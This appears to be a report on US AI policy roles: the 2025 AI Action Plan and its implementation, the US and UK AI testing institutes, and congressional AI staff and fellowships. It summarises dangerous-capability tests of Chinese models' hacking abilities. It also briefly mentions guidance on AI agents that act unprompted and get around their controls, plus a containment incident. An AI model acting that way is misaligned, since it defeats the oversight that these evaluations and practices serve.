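Nearly all of this comes from Ball, in an interview with a friend and trivia teammate. He had good reason to make the process sound clever, but he also volunteered what he was bad at. His account of drafting matches the advice of Tom Kalil, a senior official in the same office under Obama, whose maxim was "Own the paper".

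### Why he left after four months

Ball announced his departure on 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out. On his last day he gave his reasons in *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said that implementation was a form of management, and that he expected to do only a "b plus job" of it in a place where that wasn't good enough. Getting intelligence agencies to follow a recommendation, for instance, takes years of relationships with them, and he had barely met them. He also wanted to test ideas in public, which a White House employee cannot do without causing trouble for the president.

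After four months in government, Dean Ball returned to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. In June 2026 he moved to OpenAI to lead a new team on the company's AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). His time in government had clearly added to his career capital. He still recommends such jobs to people who accept that they would represent the president and not themselves.

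Ball's departure complicates the claim that influence lies in implementation, because he agreed that implementation was the hard part but left it to others. He had also observed that agencies carry out only the parts of executive orders that have deadlines, and his plan could not impose any.

### What agencies did with the plan

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest count so far. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations and looks for public evidence on each as of 27 August 2026.

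| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" here means only that an agency had produced the document, programme or purchasing arrangement the plan called for. Agencies did best where they could act alone. The General Services Administration negotiated government-wide access to commercial AI systems, and the US testing centre published evaluations of several Chinese models. Agencies achieved less when a recommendation depended on construction, new money or another country's agreement. The count can't be compared directly with Stanford's figures for Biden's order, because Stanford was checking tasks the White House had already declared finished.

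The export programme shows that implementation tends to slow down after a programme has been set up. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department help companies sell complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. Trump backed this with Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. By late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, Ball's recommendation had led to an office, a procedure and 78 applications, but the department had not publicly named a winning package and no sale had been announced. Two federal lenders had prepared to finance the exports, but the Wilson Center found no public commitment of money to a selected package.

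### Sacks, the June 2026 order and Clayton

While Ball was drafting, the best-known AI official in the White House was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Trump had made him his AI "czar", an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. Sacks left the post in March 2026 but was still influential two months later.

In May, White House staff had an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ready for Trump to sign. It would have set up voluntary government vetting of new models before release but postponed deciding what to do if a model proved dangerous, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). On 21 May Trump called it off. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Sacks had phoned him to warn that the order could burden a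 young industry. Axios reported that the heads of Meta and xAI, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the decision. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Sacks secured only a delay, and in June Trump signed an AI security order that also relied on voluntary testing. According to The Blaze, the order gave the Treasury and the National Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for 30 days before sharing it with anyone else. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from a legal policy institute, cites the administration's susceptibility to outside interests as a reason to doubt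 its oversight of AI. Supporters of lighter rules can reply that Sacks gave the president an argument his own staff had underrated. Sacks had already left the White House, but he had more influence over what happened to the May text than the people who had drafted and cleared it.

In October, Trump named Jay Clayton AI czar. Clayton, a lawyer and former head of the securities regulator, had become director of national intelligence only in August. Trump put him in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its members include the vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks is an outside adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026). The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which puts its deadline in mid-February 2027.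 At the same meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Clayton reached the most senior AI post in the White House without a career in AI policy, but whoever drafts his report will already need to know the subject.

### How long the influence lasted

Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months. The Action Plan has already lasted longer, and has remained in place for more than a year since Ball left government. But the president who issued it is still in office, so no successor has had the chance to discard it.

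Shortly before leaving, Buchanan predicted more continuity than change under Trump, because much of the work on infrastructure and national security was not partisan. He was wrong about the order itself but partly right about the substance. In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued a separate order on building AI data centres on federal land. Trump's staff rescinded that too, and Ball deliberately gave the idea less prominence in the plan. Even so, the Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites by April 2025 and later chose four for a first round. Both administrations wanted data centres built quickly, so they may have reached the same policy independently rather than through the lasting influence of Biden's staff.

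A better candidate is a set of rules on synthetic DNA, which a malicious buyer could use to make a pathogen. Under Biden's 2023 order, officials drew up a framework in 2024 that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers who attest that they screen their orders. Ball's plan called for stronger enforcement and for his former office to organise a way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. In August 2026, the Wilson Center could find no public sign of either. Laboratories were still working under the 2024 framework, nineteen months after Trump revoked the order behind it.

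## Government AI testing in Britain and the United States

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order but kept the US testing centre, one of the offices that had carried out the order. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre's staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain has an institute that does the same job, and both governments launched theirs in the first week of November 2023.

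Both countries have since changed governing party and renamed their institutes. The British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. Transformer is an AI policy news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded CSET.

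### How Britain built its institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team under a venture capitalist that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge who had become an adviser to the technology secretary, helped found the AI taskforce. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, who had co-founded an investment firm for start-ups, organised the international AI summit at Bletchley Park as Sunak's representative.

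None of the three had spent long in government. The government had announced the money before Hogarth arrived, but he used it quickly. The department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI when he started. He recruited from universities and AI companies, and hired outside testing groups so that work could begin before the team was complete. He also reported directly to the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, a career civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office, ran the organisation day to day, so the newcomers had a director who knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

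To compete for researchers, the institute adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary. In 2024 and 2025 it advertised research posts paying about £65,000 to £145,000. That is generous for the civil service but far less than the same people could earn at a frontier AI company.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and eight months later Labour won the general election. Hogarth stayed on as chair. Clifford wrote an AI action plan for the new government and then spent part of 2025 as Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change brought the institute's language closer to the Trump administration's, but the institute continued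 to test for dangerous abilities.

The institute's staff have also kept their connections to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is now the prime minister's AI adviser as well. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute publishes much of its work. In a 2026 study of models whose weights anyone can download, AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of test. The first is a set of short tasks that measure particular hacking skills at four levels of difficulty. The second requires a model to plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

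### The American institute under Biden and Trump

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute on Biden's instructions. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. She had been an economic policy aide at the White House, where she worked on the AI order. Two months later Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, and had advised the British taskforce. In August the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year it had jointly tested unreleased models with its British counterpart.

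Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), after which the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

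The centre's priorities changed more than its methods. A March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), lists five priorities: spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, securing American systems in use, and protecting them from adversaries. The centre still tests for dangerous abilities. Its official duties, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a diplomatic task with little connection to measurement.

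### What the technical staff do

Testers depend on voluntary agreements for access to models that companies have not released. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

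A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what the work involves. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so users and officials had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

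The testers chose tasks that measure different parts of a cyberattack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash to running any code an attacker wants on the victim's machine. The other main test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

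| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | Not given | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

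These numbers depend on how the tests were designed. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally requires the developer's help, to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and might have succeeded more often with a larger allowance. With only ten attempts, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is more informative.

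The testers also combine results from many tasks into one score to compare models that took different tests. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's combined score was less certain than other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone.

Staff then have to explain what the result means. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They warned that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way in. The model succeeded once in ten attempts under these conditions, which a careless summary could misreport as an ability to break into any company.

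Neither institute can order a company to fix a problem or hold back a model, but the company can act on a test result, and so can officials elsewhere in government who have legal powers. The British institute seems to achieve more under this arrangement. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers discovered and none that the American centre did. That comparison may understate the American centre's work, since companies don't have to publish everything a government tells them.

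The US Commerce Department's testing centre had little influence on the department's use of export controls to block Mythos and Fable in 2026. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

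### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the centre, but he held the job for four days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was known for research on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The company was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", and her sources said this happened while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The department gave no reason, so its statement is compatible with the Post's account. Burns's employment history was not a secret, so the episode also suggests that the department and the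 White House had not agreed on the appointment beforehand.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government career. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Energy Department, where he ran the Office of Science during Trump's first term (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had also spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary.

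Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The reporting supports this for Burns, but the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall resigned, and nobody has publicly shown that he was forced out.

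### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources but identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented Trump's June order on AI security. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

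The Republican senator Ted Budd then asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers and companies used its findings (Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August for the specific justification for the instruction. Both letters rely on press reports, so they show concern in both parties but do not independently confirm that anyone gave the instruction.

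The centre's later publications make a complete ban unlikely. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026), concluding that the model was probably the most capable downloadable one when it was released. The Kimi K3 report followed six days later. In October the centre and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody asked for and get around the controls on them. These include shutting the agent down, keeping the evidence and notifying the government. According to NIST, the centre is also inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases what a person can do.

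Every model evaluation on that news list from Trump's second term concerns a Chinese system. American models appear in the Kimi K3 report, but only for comparison. The June instruction may therefore have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it within weeks. Khanna raised another possible restriction, citing reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If the reports are right, the centre had stopped publishing something that Dean Ball's Action Plan specifically asked for.

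Some officials complained to the Journal that the June order's classified process, which measures models' hacking abilities, duplicated what the centre already did. Budd notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Outsiders cannot check a classified test or learn from its mistakes, though there is a reasonable case for secrecy when a report could help attackers.

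### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. About six months earlier, around the time Burns was removed, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

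The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The same story says the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that it has "stopped publishing its research". The claim about publishing is too broad, given the October guidance.

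Transformer's higher figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The two comparisons are consistent, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million.

Critics of the move fear that political officials will change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports the hope of prominence, because the people who made it mostly worked in or near the White House and the centre's staff did not. The publishing pause supports the critics' fear, because Cairncross had reportedly helped to impose it. But the centre was never very independent. Lutnick could already choose its director and priorities, so the move mainly changes which political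 officials control it.

More money would have to come from Congress. Transformer reports that one draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, but it lost most Democratic support because it would also preempt (override) state AI laws. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would still be about a quarter of the British budget.

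### Why the two institutes fared differently

A head of government's support helped both institutes start, and neither disappeared when its sponsor left office. Starmer's government wanted much the same organisation as Sunak's, with some of the same people, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. Sunak's personal interest gave the British institute money and staff early, but could not have protected it from a hostile successor.

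Legal status explains little of the difference between the two bodies, because the British institute began without a statute of its own and still has no regulatory powers. A law like the one before Congress would make the American centre harder to abolish, though nobody is trying to abolish it. If the law only described the centre's current duties, a president could still replace its director or ignore its results.

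Money probably explains much of the difference in output. A team with more than three times the staff can test more models and build harder tests, and companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who find faults the companies missed. According to Transformer, the American centre still has some of the strongest technical people in Washington. Its problem is less the quality of its staff than their small number and limited influence, and a larger budget would not have saved Burns.

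The top British salary of £145,000 was worth roughly $190,000, close to the 2025 ceiling of about $195,000 on the main American civil service pay scale, so pay is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Britain's special allowance mostly raised its pay to a level the US government could already offer. Fast hiring and job security may matter more to a researcher giving up a company salary in either country.

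The two governments also have different interests. The leading AI companies are American, so a damaging result from the US centre affects companies that the president wants to promote and whose executives can contact him directly. British officials mostly test other countries' products, which may make it easier for them to publish results, but they also depend more on foreign companies being willing to give them access.

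Burns's ties to one company mattered only because that company was in a dispute with the administration. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic before he became chair in Britain, and the government dealt with the conflict of interest by having him give up his holdings in companies that built such models. Christiano had been one of the outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, and he resigned when he joined the American institute in 2024. He was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, after Kelly, Burns and Fall had left their more prominent jobs.

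## Congress: fellows and legislative staff

Only Congress can give the American testing centre a bigger budget or write its duties into law. Few of its 535 voting members know much about AI, so they rely on aides to turn their concerns into bills. A House member may employ only 18 permanent staff, some of whom answer letters or manage the member's diary. One technologist who became a Democratic representative's aide in 2025 covered emerging technology, labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications, according to TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technical experts in congressional offices.

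### What an aide can change

An aide usually begins with a memo that explains a problem and recommends a response. If the member agrees, the aide works out what the bill should require and who must comply, and lawyers in a nonpartisan drafting office turn that into legal text. The aide then negotiates with other offices to win cosponsors and with the staff of the committee that has to approve the bill. Staff often settle definitions and thresholds among themselves and take only the disagreements they can't resolve to the members.

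Committee aides also suggest witnesses for hearings and write questions for members to ask. TechCongress says its fellows helped organise the May 2023 Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman testified that a new agency should license the most capable models.

Aides have a less visible tool called report language, the explanation and instructions a committee publishes alongside a bill. It isn't law, but agencies usually follow it, particularly when it comes from the committee that sets their budget. An aide can use it to request a study or tell an agency how to spend money without getting a separate bill passed.

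Most bills never reach a vote of the full chamber, so aides look for a bill that has to pass and try to attach their text to it. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes a Senate amendment, filed by a Republican and a Democrat, that would have extended export controls to the remote use of chips. Saif Khan had wanted to close this gap in the controls in 2021.

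Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote on it. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, can allow any relevant amendment, only a chosen list, or none at all. Even a well-written amendment from an aide can therefore depend on party leaders to reach a vote.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 congressional aides helped add a ban on state AI regulation to a bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states and localities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems, except laws that encouraged their use. *Ban on AI State Regulation Removed From Big Beautiful Bill*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, cites a Wall Street Journal account in which people familiar with the process said the ban was added in May. They named aides on the House Energy and Commerce Committee among those involved.

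The bill was President Trump's main tax and spending package, which Republicans expected to pass with only their own votes. The House approved it by a single vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have opposed the bill because of it. Given the one-vote margin, the aides' text passed the House partly because she hadn't noticed it.

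In the Senate, Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote requirement but excludes provisions with little to do with spending or revenue, so they rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. A late compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

House leaders used the defence bill that autumn to try again to override state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating language for the measure. Jones reports in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA* that the White House and technology companies joined the push. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the measure, as did unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers, according to Americans for Responsible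 Innovation, an advocacy group that also campaigned against it. Negotiators left it out of the final text in December, despite Trump's support, according to a news story reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025).

The president, the House leadership and much of the industry supported the ban, but it failed twice in six months. Putting it into a huge bill had let its backers skip hearings and coalition building. Once opponents noticed it, few senators were committed to defending it.

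A much less conspicuous provision survived in the same defence bill. It covers how the military should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The final text combined House and Senate versions. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape both, which would be a success for outside drafters, but the group has an interest in claiming credit. Such a provision places almost no burden on companies or states, so hardly anyone had a reason to fight it. The Senate committee had already approved its version of the whole bill by 26 votes to 1, according to Mintz (2025).

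In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived the idea of overriding state AI laws in a milder form. Their draft would preempt those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the earlier proposal, it had a Democratic backer and included national rules to replace the state laws, although one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

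### Two ways in from outside

A policy fellowship pays an outside expert to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term. It is one of the quickest ways for someone with technical knowledge but no political contacts to start working in Congress. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship are two of the main programmes for people who work on AI.

| | TechCongress | Horizon Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
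| First fellows | 2016 | 2022 |
| Where they work | Congress only | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
| Who can apply | Technologists with at least two years' experience | Experts in AI, biotechnology and similar fields, including new graduates |
| Length | 11 or 13 months | 6 months for juniors, otherwise 12, with a possible second term |
| Yearly pay | $96,750 for senior fellows | $78,000 for juniors, $130,000 for fellows, $190,000 or more for senior fellows |
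| Placed by 2026 | About 140 | More than 80, plus a 2026 class of 35 |
| Afterwards | A third in government, a third in think tanks or civil society, a third in industry | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs |

Travis Moore, who had spent six years working for a House Democrat, founded TechCongress. Applicants submit two essays, a policy memo and a CV without their name on it, so the first readers don't know whose work they are judging. Two interviews and reference checks follow, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Fellows then get three weeks of training in how Congress works and about three more to find an office that will take them.

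The match can depend on luck. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, a move she called "totally unexpected" (QOSHE, *Trading startups for statutes*, 2026, a repost of a Roll Call column).

TechCongress says it places equal numbers of fellows with the two parties. Its *Where They're Serving* lists eight of the 15 fellows of 2026 in Democratic offices, six in Republican offices, and one with the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the job descriptions mention AI by name. One fellow works on AI and chip policy for the House committee on competition with China, and another works on AI governance for the Democratic senator Brian Schatz. Trahan also has a fellow, but he works mainly on privacy, so his placement there isn't evidence that he wrote any of her AI bill.

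Horizon came out of the same network as the people who wrote the chip export controls. Its co-founder and its senior programme director both came from CSET, and Jason Matheny once sat on its advisory board. It selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship*. Fellows train part-time from January to March, spend the spring looking for a host and start work in the summer. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Horizon also runs a faster scheme that sends people with policy experience straight into executive branch offices.

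Both programmes report that practically every fellow finds a host, but the host offices don't pay the fellows' salaries, so the number of fellows Congress later hires with its own money is better evidence of demand. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the programme's first 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff at some point by the end of 2025. This figure also measures progress towards one of the programme's goals, which an early evaluation listed as persuading Congress to hire its own technical experts.

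Some of the other retention figures may count more than government jobs. TechCongress's recruitment text has said that over two thirds of its fellows stay in the "public sector", while its guide for applicants puts only a third in government. These figures are consistent if "public sector" includes think tanks and civil society. Horizon's figure of over 90% covers both policy and government jobs.

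These numbers show that fellows stay in policy, but not that the fellowship kept them there or that they changed any policy. People who apply for a year in Washington presumably already want a policy career. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help to show whether the fellowship made a difference, but neither programme has published such a comparison. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, found in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service, but judged it too early to be confident about the fellowship's effect on their careers.

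TechCongress says that a fellow rarely gets a law passed, and it defines success mainly by what fellows learn. In its 2026 training, it presented two former fellows' projects as examples of the fellowship "at its peak". One fellow had worked for Senator Ron Wyden on a bill about accountability for automated decisions, and the other for the House Energy and Commerce Committee on a national privacy bill. Neither bill became law. TechCongress also credits fellows with an achievement that did become law, the 2021 act banning imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that forced labour wasn't involved. But that act had strong support in both parties, and TechCongress doesn't say what would have happened without the fellow.

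### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, with Horizon at its centre. The story linked the network to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics told Politico that the advisers were drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and towards speculative ones.

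Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar case from the right. It traced $2.9 million of start-up money to Open Philanthropy and a further $11.8 million in 2023 to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who also fund Open Philanthropy. It also examined Horizon fellows' work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones.

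Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The article therefore establishes only that the fellow and the bill came from the same office, not that the fellow wrote it. Many Republicans who are hawkish on China wanted tighter chip controls for their own reasons. The Senate included the bill in its version of the 2025 defence act, but Congress dropped it from the final one.

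Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that the AI industry was placing its staff in Congress to write its own rules, and called this "a conflict of interest". The charge is loosely worded, since Horizon's main early funders were foundations, not AI companies, but it has some basis because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and has donors across the political spectrum. It said that hosts decide what fellows work on, though its founder had told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts decide together. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

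Horizon's defence addresses the accusation that a donor gives fellows orders, but not the subtler influence a donor has by choosing which expertise to fund. Paying for experts on AI and biotechnology, but not on housing or pensions, makes Congress more likely to spend time on AI and biotechnology. All funders of expertise, including companies and unions, have this effect to some extent, but it matters more when one donor provides most of the money. TechCongress tries to limit the problem by refusing corporate donations and capping each funder at 20% of its budget.

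Congress allows outside organisations to pay fellows under certain conditions. Under House guidance, the programme must be mainly educational, and a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. The Senate requires anyone with outside pay who works there full-time for more than 90 days a year to agree in writing to its code of conduct. Fellows must also follow the same rules on gifts and speaking fees as ordinary staff. TechCongress also requires fellows to sign a statement that neither they nor their partner or dependants have a disqualifying interest, and fellows may have to disclose their finances.

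Rules like these work best when the benefit to the sponsor is financial. If the sponsor is a foundation that wants the government to take a certain risk more seriously, almost any competent work on that risk could count as benefiting the foundation. A strict reading of the rules would bar fellows from the subject they were chosen to work on, while a loose reading would do little to reassure critics.

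### Turnover, pay and experience

Fellows fill a staffing gap that Congress partly created. Congressional Research Service studies of House offices have typically found that legislative aides leave a job after one to three years. Pay is one reason. The House set a minimum salary of $45,000 only in September 2022, and a former aide can usually earn more as a lobbyist. A Horizon fellow earning $130,000 may have to take a large pay cut to accept a junior post in a member's office.

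Job security is also poor. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became staff in 2025, one joined Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, with a portfolio that included AI and export controls, and another joined Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois. Neither member ran for re-election in 2026, so both offices close in January.

Political scientists have tried to measure what Congress loses when experienced staff leave. In a chapter of *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman matched House payroll records with a score for how many bills each member introduces, how far the bills get and how important they are. Members with more experienced legislative staff tended to score higher. Good staff may make members more effective, or effective members may attract and keep good staff.

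Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) address part of this problem in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* by following senior aides who moved from one member to another. Members who had employed the same aide at different times were more similar in their effectiveness and voting than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Aides may still choose bosses who are like their old ones, but the two studies together make it more likely than not that experienced aides matter. Neither study is about AI or about fellows, who mostly arrive with technical knowledge and no experience of Congress.

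### AI bills at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced on 23 July with Trahan among its cosponsors. The largest developers would have the heaviest duties, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

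A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. He wanted to add rules on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This was a small policy window for an aide who had the wording ready.

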